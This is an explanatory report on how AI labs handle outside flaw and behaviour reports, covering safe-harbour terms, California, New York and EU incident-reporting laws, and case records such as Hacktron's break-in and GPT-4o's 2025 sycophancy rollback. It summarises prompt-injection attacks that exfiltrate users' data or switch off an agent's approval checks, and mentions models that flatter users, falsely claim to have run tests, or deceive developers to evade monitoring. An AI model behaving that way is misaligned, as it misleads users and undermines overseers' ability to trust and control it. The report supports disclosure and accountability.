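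They cite no lawsuit by an AI company against a good-faith researcher. Their examples are legal action against conventional security researchers and OpenAI's response to a copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times*. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's tests of OpenAI's model amounted to hacking. So AI researchers have so far faced mainly the threat of a lawsuit, although even a weak claim can be expensive to defend against.

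Some violations of both laws are also crimes. In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. This does not stop a company from suing, and it may not cover much AI research. The department defines such research as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability", which does not describe testing whether a model flatters its users. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at the bounty platform HackerOne, makes a similar point in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. According to Cohen and Sherrets in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, HackerOne has asked the department to extend its policy to AI research and has supported an exemption from copyright law. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an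 exemption, partly because it attributed the researchers' difficulties to the platforms' control of access rather than to section 1201.

The uncertainty affects what people choose to study. In informal discussions with peers, Longpre and colleagues heard of researchers who picked milder tests, such as text instead of images, or shared sensitive results only with close contacts. They point out that this sample leaves out anyone who gave up on the research, so it could understate the problem, but they also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Researchers can avoid the account problem by studying models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama, though that doesn't help someone who has noticed a fault in ChatGPT.

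### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two voluntary commitments. The first, a *legal safe harbour*, is a promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's disclosure rules. The company would treat the work as authorised under the CFAA, make no DMCA claim, and waive any of its terms that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

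The second, a *technical safe harbour*, protects researchers' accounts. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, and would not restrict research because the results might embarrass it. It would also set up an access programme with independent review, offer a transparent appeal to anyone it suspends, and reinstate accounts suspended for legitimate work. In return, researchers would stay within scope, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

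To keep attackers from gaining protection by claiming to be researchers, the proposal makes protection depend on what a person did, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards. Someone who sold a working jailbreak instead of reporting it would have no protection. The proposal also treats it as essential that the company not be the sole judge of good faith, since it could then withdraw protection whenever it disliked a finding.

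Judging conduct afterwards works well for lawsuits, which come after the research, but less well for account suspensions, because a company usually has to decide whether to block someone while the suspicious prompts are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to address this. A university or non-profit organisation could vet researchers in advance, give them access through its own API keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could keep its ordinary moderation and promise a fair appeal. They admit that a company could undermine the first option by choosing only a few partners. The appeal would be easier to introduce, but a researcher might be locked out for weeks awaiting a decision.

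### The terms on offer in 2026

OpenAI was the first to act, extending its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. Its November 2025 bounty rules protect research on model behaviour generally. They also authorise testing that follows OpenAI's policy and give that policy precedence over the company's other agreements, which helps researchers whose tests would otherwise break the usage terms. Researchers could also cite the authorisation when appealing an account suspension, since OpenAI was one of three companies where Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process in 2024.

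Anthropic's public terms are narrower. The company promises not to take legal action against people who research and disclose vulnerabilities under its policy, but it excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from the vulnerabilities covered. Someone who emails Anthropic a jailbreak, as the company invites people to do, therefore has no explicit promise under that policy. Longpre and colleagues criticised Anthropic and Meta in 2024 for reserving "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith. Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy still had that wording, although the company says it will generally presume good faith in people who follow its rules. The company also promises that later policy changes won't affect vulnerabilities already disclosed.

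At both companies, a researcher who publishes a vulnerability before getting permission breaks the policy and may lose the safe harbour. Since Anthropic sets no deadline for giving permission, a researcher who hears nothing must either wait indefinitely or publish without protection. The 2024 proposal avoids this by ending the duty of confidentiality on a date agreed in advance.

HackerOne's standard terms come closest to the legal half of the proposal. HackerOne (2026) launched them in January for companies that run programmes on its platform. Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company that adopts them agrees:

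- to treat good-faith AI research on its own systems as authorised;
- to exempt it, "on a limited basis", from terms that would interfere with it;
- not to sue researchers or report them, including for bypassing technical protections;
- to confirm their good faith, if they ask, when somebody else takes legal action.

The terms cover testing for any "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include a model that flatters users or falsely claims to have run tests. HackerOne also advises companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith. But the research has to be on the adopting company's own systems, and the researcher has to report it while the programme is active. The statement contains no promise about account suspension. A company might treat the exemption from its own terms as a reason not to ban someone, but it hasn't agreed to hear appeals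 or reinstate accounts.

Companies choose whether to adopt HackerOne's safe harbours. The older one, for security research, is on by default in new programmes, but companies have to select the one for AI. Neither changes a programme's scope, so a company can promise not to sue over a report that it still won't accept. It is unclear whether Anthropic has adopted the AI terms. The field for them is blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy, but so is the field for the default security terms, so this is weak evidence either way.

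*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. The HackerOne terms have since given companies a ready-made way to promise not to sue. Protection against account suspension has progressed much less, although suspension is the penalty researchers have actually suffered. One likely reason is that a company that never planned to sue gives up little by promising not to, whereas fair appeals need staff and may leave some attackers with access for longer.

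### What the law requires of a lab

A safe harbour limits what a company can do to a researcher, but doesn't require it to act on the researcher's report. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require companies to report serious problems to public authorities.

California's rules are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and cover four kinds of "critical safety incident":

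- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

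A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. These thresholds exclude nearly all the anomalies that outsiders report. Without a catastrophe, neither the gap that Korman found in Copilot's audit log nor a decline in a model's coding ability would qualify. The fourth category covers only deception aimed at the developer, so it excludes a coding assistant that falsely tells its user it has run tests.

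In California, outsiders can confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through the portal described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review reports from developers, but reviewing reports from the public is optional. Developers must also publish a way for people to contact them when they release a new model. An email address would probably meet this requirement, even if the developer didn't reply to messages.

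New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the Act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and has a reporting channel for the public. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state's attorney general enforces the law and private individuals have no right to sue under it. A researcher whose warning a lab ignored could therefore complain to the state but could not sue the lab under the Act.

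The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The Code covers harm less extreme than the American laws do, such as a single death or serious damage to someone's health. Signatories also agree to look for incidents in research papers, media reports and social media posts, and to tell users and other third parties how to report them.

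The Code has its own safe harbour for independent evaluators to whom a company gives access. Signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. Ordinarily, a company can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, which is a firmer limit than OpenAI's 90-day aim. But a user who finds a fault while using an ordinary account may not count as an evaluator.

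The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers the security of hardware and software products, including installed apps and the remote services they depend on. Its reporting duties were due to start on 11 September 2026. They apply when a manufacturer learns of a severe security incident or an "actively exploited" vulnerability, meaning one that a malicious actor has already used. A researcher's demonstration of an attack on their own account doesn't show malicious use, so it wouldn't by itself require the manufacturer to report.

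| Text | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Can an outsider's report start the clock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Only if receiving it counts as "discovering" the incident |
| SB 53, urgent cases | Discovery that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours | As above |
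| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Depends on the reading of the trigger |
| EU Code of Practice | Awareness that the company's model was involved in a serious incident, or reasonable suspicion of it | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, if it gives good grounds for suspicion |
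| Cyber Resilience Act | Awareness of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | A national cybersecurity response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Yes, if it contains reliable evidence of a real attack or incident |

How a law defines the start of a reporting deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. California's SB 53 starts the clock when a lab has "discovered" a critical safety incident, but doesn't define the word. Suppose a lab receives and reads a researcher's good evidence of an incident on 1 March and confirms the incident on 1 April. The deadline is 16 March if discovery means reading the evidence, or 16 April if it means confirming the incident.

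Published descriptions of New York's law differ on the same point. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, developers must report whenever they "reasonably believe" that an incident has occurred. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, written before the March amendment, states that the 72 hours start when the developer determines that one has occurred. In the example above, the report could be due by 4 March under the first reading and by 4 April under the second.

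None of these four texts requires a lab to acknowledge or answer an outside researcher's report. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring an investigation. From December 2027, manufacturers must have a coordinated disclosure policy, a contact address, and procedures for handling vulnerabilities that outsiders report. These duties cover security vulnerabilities, not model behaviour in general. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to raise concerns about catastrophic risk and to update them monthly on the investigation, but it gives outsiders who report the same risk no right to updates.

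### Whether a reporting duty speeds up an investigation

California's legislators say in SB 53 that timely reports let public authorities respond to emerging risks. A reporting duty could also change what happens inside a lab. If an outside report describes a possible critical safety incident, the company's lawyers need to know quickly whether it is one, and they can ask senior engineers to find out. The public portal adds some pressure, because a researcher who gets no reply can use it to report the problem to the state. An official might then ask the company when it first heard of the problem. Developers who violate SB 53 face civil penalties, and the law also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

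The same duty gives a lab a reason not to investigate thoroughly. If the deadline runs only from confirmation, a lab can avoid it, along with paperwork, regulatory scrutiny and possibly bad publicity, by leaving a report unconfirmed. A lab could try a prompt ten times, see no fault and close the case. A real but rare fault would probably not appear in ten attempts, so a regulator would struggle to tell deliberate neglect from an honest but inadequate check.

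This temptation is weaker when the rules require a lab to report on reasonable belief or suspicion, because the evidence it already holds can start the reporting period even if nobody investigates further. Confidentiality also weakens it. In the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack, developers' incident reports are exempt from California's public records act, so a lab can admit a problem to the state without necessarily admitting it to the press. The same exemption means that outside researchers may never learn that the lab confirmed their finding.

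No results are available yet to settle the argument. New York's law isn't in force, and California's first annual summary is due in 2027. The summaries will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, so they are unlikely to show whether a particular lab delayed acting on an outsider's warning. The state may not have that information either. A report under SB 53 must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to give the date the developer discovered the incident or the date of the first outside report, and without those dates the state can't tell how long the lab took to act.

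## Case records: reports of security flaws

Researchers sometimes publish when they reported a flaw, when the lab first answered, and when it fixed the problem. California does not ask labs for these dates. Most of the detailed accounts from 2026 concern OpenAI. Two of them, from the security firm Hacktron and the Objective-See Foundation, describe flaws in the company's login system and in the software around ChatGPT, rather than in a model's behavior. They matter here because a security flaw with a working demonstration is about the easiest kind of report for a lab to accept, so if such a report stalls, a vague complaint about a model is unlikely to do better.

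### Hacktron's break-in

Hacktron's researchers looked for a way into OpenAI through its public help forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes the sequence almost hour by hour. The names are the online handles of Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini. Early on Saturday 25 July 2026 the researchers took control of the forum, and between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC they submitted a report through OpenAI's bounty programme on Bugcrowd.

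That afternoon they used a weakness in OpenAI's login system to get into employees' ChatGPT accounts. From one account they opened a harmless proposed change in the company's internal code, proving their access without having to read anything sensitive. They added this to the report, messaged friends at OpenAI on X, and stopped testing at about 15:30. At 22:49 OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem.

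OpenAI confirmed a fix within about 14 hours of the report, according to CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*. The fix came seven to nine hours after the researchers reached the internal code and alerted their friends, so the timeline doesn't show how fast OpenAI would have acted on the morning report alone.

Despite the repair, OpenAI received the researchers coolly, as the *New York Times* described on 29 September 2026 in an article that DT Next reprinted. In a Slack channel shared with Hacktron, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths to demonstrate the company's vulnerabilities. "We just felt like they were angry at us," Pedhapati told the newspaper. Stuckey later apologised. On 1 September OpenAI marked the report as resolved and paid $6,500. It said that its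 bounty rules exclude testing of the forum and that the award was only for the finding on OpenAI's side.

Stuckey had some reason to be annoyed. The researchers entered the employees' accounts after they had already filed their report, and people connect those accounts to email, Slack and code. A security team watching a stranger do this can't know at first that the stranger means well. But the demonstration also made the report much harder to close. A triager could easily have closed a report about the forum alone, because it would have concerned another company's software on a site outside the bounty's scope.

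The article also says that OpenAI "initially disregarded" researchers who brought it findings. That doesn't fit Hacktron's own account very well. rootxharsh and colleagues thank OpenAI for its attention to detail and "fast resolution of this issue", and according to their timeline, OpenAI fixed the flaw the day they reported it.

OpenAI told outsiders much less about the flaw than it told the people who found it. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the company had narrowed the permissions on the forum's sign-in tokens and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. His statement did not cover how long the weakness had existed or whether anyone else had used it. The Hacker News, a security news site unrelated to the discussion forum Hacker News, noted in September that OpenAI had not publicly described the login flaw.

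Discourse received its own report about the forum software on the same Saturday, through HackerOne. It replied on Sunday, had a fix and an extra safeguard ready on Monday, and published a security advisory on Tuesday. This is the best-documented example of a quick and complete response in the 2026 cases, and it comes from a conventional software company. Discourse had a practical reason to publish, because people who run their own copies of its software had to rebuild them, while OpenAI could repair its login system centrally. Microsoft gave a similar reason for not issuing a number for Korman's finding. Neither OpenAI's nor Microsoft's customers learned anything about their exposure before the fix.

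### Objective-See's report in the queue

In September 2026 researchers at Objective-See, a non-profit that studies security and privacy risks, reported a flaw that affected ChatGPT users whose devices an attacker had already compromised. The attacker could read the user's entire chat history and interact invisibly with their browser sessions. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst at the foundation, told the *Times* that the report stalled in the official bounty programme. It reached the right engineers only after he wrote directly to friends at OpenAI and to Stuckey, all of whom he found responsive.

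OpenAI then fixed the flaw, paid $500, and acknowledged it in its release notes in the last days of September without giving details. The whole sequence took less than a month, which is quick compared with the 90 days that researchers often allow before publishing, and the delay probably did little harm. It is more worrying that Wardle ended the delay by messaging OpenAI's security chief, because few people who find a flaw in ChatGPT can do that and expect an answer.

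Wardle considered the payment low for such a severe flaw. An attacker had to control the device already to exploit it, and someone in that position can often read much else on the machine. This may partly explain the amount. It may also explain why a triager put the report behind others, although that is a guess.

Pusateri told the *Times*, as reprinted by DT Next, that OpenAI takes any security report seriously and took immediate action on flaws that independent researchers raised. He also said that the company recognised "a need to move faster". The claim of immediate action is accurate for Hacktron's report. It can be accurate for Objective-See's only if the time is counted from when the engineers saw the report, and a reporter cannot control when that happens.

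A researcher who posts as bflesch had earlier described a similar obstacle after reporting a ChatGPT flaw in early 2025. He says a triager could have checked the flaw by running a single command, but the triagers on Bugcrowd asked him for videos and screenshots. He then looked for someone at OpenAI who would care about the problem and failed to reach anyone.

This may have more to do with bounty platforms than with AI companies. Rogers, another security researcher, says a Bugcrowd triager rejected his report about software from Opera, the browser company, because it didn't include a video. Rogers objected that he could easily fake a video of his own terminal. He then wrote to the software's developer, who fixed the flaw, and an advisory followed.

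Staff who sort reports for many client companies can't know each product well, and they see a lot of worthless submissions, so asking for a recording is an easy way to filter them. But it works poorly for flaws that show up in a line of text. Rogers and Wardle both got past the queue because they could reach someone who understood the software, while bflesch had no such contact and got no further.

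### A data leak or an invention

If ChatGPT shows a user what appears to be a stranger's medical file, the text may have leaked from another user's account, which would be a serious breach. The model may also have made it up or memorised it during training. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and their co-authors disclosed in 2023 that ChatGPT could output its training data. These cases can look identical to the user, but each needs a different response from the lab.

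In *URGENT* (2026), Adam Uzonyi, who runs a programming school, says he was using ChatGPT normally when it gave him detailed health information that did not come from his account or files. He reported it through OpenAI's bounty programme as a failure to keep users' data apart. A reviewer closed the report as "Not reproducible", saying it lacked the information needed to replicate the finding, and asked for proof of impact. Uzonyi sent a related report insisting that the data was real, and a reviewer marked it as a duplicate. He then filed a third with "URGENT: CRITICAL DATA BREACH" in its title.

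The original report was later reopened. A reviewer told Uzonyi that a broader internal review had validated the underlying technical issue, which "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI gave the report the highest priority rating, P1, paid $2,000 and marked it resolved. He asked when he could publish, and the company said that its analysis was still under way and that for now he could say only that he had submitted a report and received an award. Bugcrowd's site now shows his account as disclosed.

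Uzonyi's account contradicts itself on the most important point. In the abstract, he writes that OpenAI confirmed the data was authentic and belonged to another user. Later, he writes that OpenAI did not confirm this, or even that the output contained personal information. The safe reading is that OpenAI found and fixed a real fault it considered critical, and that it remains unsettled whether Uzonyi saw a real patient's file. It is also unclear whether his persistence led to the internal review or OpenAI would have carried it out anyway.

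The report was difficult for the first reviewer to judge. Uzonyi could not reproduce the output, and in one of his titles he attributed it to a prompt injection, although he acknowledges that there was no injected text. OpenAI expects prompt injections reported to its safety bounty to work at least half the time, so the label may have led the reviewer to apply a standard that Uzonyi's report could not meet.

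A case from the previous year shows why a reviewer might suspect that apparently leaked text is invented. On 29 May 2025 a researcher sent OpenAI an encrypted email about its audio transcription service. When he submitted long recordings, the service sometimes returned text that read like answers to other people's questions, in several languages. One answer was a detailed financial report on an obscure but real company. He received an automatic acknowledgement, wrote again on 10 June, and heard nothing more. On 15 July, 47 days after his first email, he published a warning that ChatGPT was leaking users' conversations.

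OpenAI's security team replied the next day with a convincing explanation. When a recording exceeded a certain limit, a bug discarded the whole input without showing an error, so the model received an empty request. Given an empty request, a language model picks a likely first token at random and continues from there, which can produce a fluent answer unrelated to anything the user asked. The researcher looked at the financial report again, saw that most of its figures were suspiciously round, and found that they didn't match public filings. He published a correction and apologised.

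OpenAI was right that there was no leak, but it left a careful report without a human answer for almost seven weeks. If the researcher had received the one-paragraph explanation in June, he would have had no reason to alarm anyone in July. He had also found a bug, since a transcription service should report an error when it drops a recording.

The two cases undercut one of Uzonyi's suggestions. He proposes treating specific, consistent personal details as a warning sign, because a language model would be unlikely to invent them coherently. The financial report was specific and coherent, but the model had invented it. His main recommendation is much stronger. He wants a reviewer with access to the company's internal records to check any report of leaked personal data before anyone closes it as not reproducible. If neither the wording of the output nor a repeat of the prompt can distinguish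 a leak from an invention, the lab can only do so by checking its own records.

Such a check takes an engineer's time and may require permission to read private conversations, so a lab can't run one for every strange answer. It could reasonably reserve the check for reports that include the time of the exchange and the full output. Wrongly closing a report of leaked data does more harm than wrongly closing most other anomaly reports, because the person whose data leaked usually doesn't know about it and can't report it.

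### Fixes that drew little attention

Coordinated disclosure seems to have worked roughly as intended for several other reports to OpenAI. The security company Check Point found that a malicious prompt could make a ChatGPT conversation secretly pass on a user's messages and files. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published on 30 March. Zenity, whose technology chief had found the gap in Copilot's audit log before Korman did, reported that a single phishing link could create a ChatGPT agent with an employee's access and switch off its approval checks. OpenAI fixed that flaw on 8 June, and Zenity's findings appeared on 24 July.

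According to dates given by The Hacker News, the finders in these two cases published 38 and 46 days after the fix. That is good evidence of cooperation, but it doesn't show how quickly the flaws were fixed, which depends on when the reports arrived. A third case went less smoothly. In November 2025 the security company Tenable published seven ChatGPT vulnerabilities and attack techniques, including ways to steal personal information from users' memories and chat histories, when OpenAI had fixed only some of them.

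Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, found a related problem in ChatGPT's Mac app in 2024. According to SC Media, an attacker could plant instructions in the app's long-term memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next, and make ChatGPT keep sending the attacker everything the user typed. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. Because the attack works through planted text but ends in data theft, a reviewer could file it under either model behaviour or security.

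Some reports reach a lab through an intermediary. Contestants at the hacking competition Pwn2Own found they could run their own code through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, if the user opened a malicious file or page. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) announced on 10 September that OpenAI had issued an update. The flaw has a CVE number, unlike the one Korman reported.

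OpenAI had an early reputation for quick repairs. *OpenAI quickly fixed account takeover bugs in ChatGPT* (Paganini, 2023) covered flaws that could have let attackers take over accounts and read chat histories, including one reported by the bounty hunter Gal Nagli. When OpenAI opened its bounty programme that April, Fortune (2023) found that reports were accepted or rejected within two hours on average. The programme had accepted 14 vulnerabilities by then and paid an average of $1,287.50 for each. The largest payment was $6,500, the same amount Hacktron received three years later for reaching OpenAI's internal code.

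The two-hour average is less informative than it sounds because it comes from the programme's first days and includes rejections, which take less work than confirmations. Wrongly closing a report within ten minutes also lowers the average.

The five sequences with the most detail compare as follows. Days count from the first report.

| Report | First answer | What came before the outcome | Outcome | Publication |
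|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktron to OpenAI, July 2026 | Fix confirmed the same day; the security chief also criticised the method | A demonstration on internal code and messages to friends | Fixed in about 14 hours; $6,500 | Day 50, by the researchers |
| Hacktron to Discourse, July 2026 | Day 1 | The report alone | Fix ready on day 2 | Day 3, by Discourse |
| Objective-See to OpenAI, September 2026 | The report stalled in the bounty queue | Messages to friends and the security chief | Fixed within the month; $500 | A release note without details, and the *Times* article |
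| Uzonyi to OpenAI, 2026 | Closed as not reproducible | Two more reports and an internal review | Rated critical and fixed; $2,000 | By the reporter, on Bugcrowd |
| Transcription text to OpenAI, May 2025 | Automatic receipt | A public warning on day 47 | Explained on day 48: a bug, but no leak | By the reporter, who later corrected it |

Only the Discourse report in the table succeeded without further effort by the reporter. In the four OpenAI cases, the reporters wrote to friends, filed again or went public before they got a satisfactory outcome. These are not typical reports, so the apparent pattern may not hold more widely.

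### Which cases become public

Researchers whose reports are ignored have more to write about, and more reason to complain, than those who get a quick fix, a payment and a polite email. A modest difference in how often the two groups publish can badly distort the public record.

Suppose a lab receives 1,000 valid reports and handles 950 of them well. If 2% of the satisfied reporters and 40% of the dissatisfied ones publish an account, there will be 19 favorable accounts and 20 unfavorable ones. About half of the published accounts would then describe bad treatment, although the lab mishandled only 5% of reports. These percentages are invented, but no published figures rule them out. The same mixture of accounts would appear if the lab mishandled half of all reports and everyone were equally likely to publish.

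Confidentiality makes well-handled reports harder to find. OpenAI promises to keep reports confidential on its side too, and many flaws in online services never get a CVE number, so the only record of such a report may be the payment to the reporter.

Other pressures work in the opposite direction. Hacktron, Check Point and Zenity sell security services, and a story about breaking into OpenAI is good advertising even when OpenAI behaved well. Reporters may also keep quiet about bad handling because they hope for further bounties, or because publishing without permission could lose them the safe harbour. People with little experience may assume their report was closed because it was bad, and never mention it. How these effects balance out is unknown, so the published cases can't show even roughly how often labs handle reports badly.

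The cases also differ in how much evidence supports them. For the Hacktron dispute, the *Times* saw copies of the messages, and both sides confirm the fix and the payment. Wardle is the only source for the delay in the Objective-See case, although OpenAI had the chance to reply. The bflesch case is likewise known only from bflesch's own account. The *Times* discloses in the article that it has a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which is a reason to read its general description of the company with some care but hardly affects the quoted messages.

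Claims can also become stronger when they are repeated. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) carries the same article under an AI-generated summary, which says that researchers found multiple flaws at OpenAI that were "initially dismissed". The summary doesn't mention that OpenAI repaired the most serious flaw on the day it received the report.

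Uzonyi's case is enough to show that a report can go from "not reproducible" to the highest priority after someone looks at the lab's own systems. The transcription case shows that a lab can be right about a report and still leave the person who filed it waiting for weeks. OpenAI and Bugcrowd could use their own records to find out how common these outcomes are, by counting how many closed reports OpenAI later reopens and measuring how long reporters wait for a human reply.

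## Case records: reports that a model's behaviour had changed

Hacktron proved its break-in in one step, by proposing a change to OpenAI's internal code, but showing that a model has got worse requires comparing its answers with earlier ones. The best-known early comparison, from 2023, had a dramatic result that many people misread.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

By the summer of 2023, many enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4, released in March, was getting worse. OpenAI denied that it had degraded the model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) checked by putting the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI still offered through its API. When asked whether a number was prime, the June version of GPT-4 seemed to do far worse than the March version.

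Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University found that all 500 numbers in the test data were prime. A model could therefore get full marks by always answering "prime", or no marks by always answering "composite" (not prime), without checking any of the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor also ran the models on 500 composite numbers, as they describe in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published by AI as Normal Technology. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that GPT-4's usual guess had changed and that the paper contained no evidence of lost ability.

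Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites to their own test. Their figures for the June version of GPT-4 show how much the choice of numbers matters:

| Numbers in the test | Score of GPT-4's June version |
|---|---|
| 500 primes | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 51.1% |

The March version scored 84.0% on the mixed test, so there was a real drop. But someone could score about the same by calling every number that ends in 5 or an even digit composite and every other number prime. Chen and colleagues drew their composites from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range end in those digits. Some examples in the paper fit this pattern. The March version recognised 16450 and 9175 as composite, but wrongly said that 4323 is not divisible by 3. These examples don't prove the model used this rule, and Chen and colleagues judged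 its reasoning mostly sound in the eight answers they read closely.

Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every composite with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts. Only about 5% of the composites in the range remain, and they are the hardest ones. This probably explains why the two researchers found the March version as bad as the June one.

Most of the drop on the mixed test came from the June version of GPT-4 not following the prompt's instruction to think step by step. Its answers averaged about four characters, just long enough for "[No]", compared with 638 in March. When Chen and colleagues left the instruction out, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%.

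The coding test had a similar weakness. An automatic judge ran each answer as GPT-4 had written it, and the share that passed fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the judge could not run code with those marks. With them removed, the June version passed 70% of the problems and the March version still passed 52%, so GPT-4 had become better at programming. A formatting change also partly explains why GPT-4's score on questions that require several lookups rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. The March version had found correct answers but written them in a form that the surrounding software could not read.

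Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do with a suitable prompt) from its behaviour (what it does with the prompt it gets). By that distinction, OpenAI could truthfully deny making GPT-4 less capable even though programs built on the model had stopped working. The two researchers acknowledge that this is little comfort to the people affected. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later summed up their finding by saying that users needed slightly different prompts to elicit the same capability.

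Press coverage left out most of this. Futurism contrasted the paper with OpenAI's insistence that its models were improving. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, a co-author of the paper, said it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had declined and suspected that people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off, but he still blamed OpenAI for changing the model without release notes. A note that the June version formatted code differently and often skipped written reasoning would have settled much of the argument.

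### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI reacted very differently two years later. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users found that the new version flattered them, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. That night its engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users already had the old version back, in a post reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

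This case was easier to handle than most such complaints. Everyone received the update within two days, so the complaints could be traced to a single change, and the old version was ready to restore. People could also easily see the fault without taking measurements.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's automated tests showed good results, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. OpenAI relied on these results and released it, which it now describes as the wrong decision.

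In its early assessment, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked useful. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree too often.

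OpenAI also uses those clicks to judge its A/B tests. A model that had learnt to please people would tend to do well on such a test, so the test was a poor check for flattery. The buttons are also one of the few ways ordinary users can report bad behaviour. A lab that treats clicks mainly as a measure of satisfaction can mistake this kind of fault for an improvement.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the planned remedies in general terms, and Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". He welcomed the longer account that followed on 2 May and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage. In that account OpenAI promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or personality even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, consider an opt-in trial phase, and announce even subtle updates, along with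 their known limitations. It had not announced the GPT‑4o update prominently because it expected people to notice little difference.

### Complaints about Codex

In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had performed worse since around 15 September, when the company released a new model for it. The complaints did not point to a single update, and much of what users wrote was impossible to check. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user calls Codex "almost unusable even for the smallest tasks", and others mostly agree or say that it hangs.

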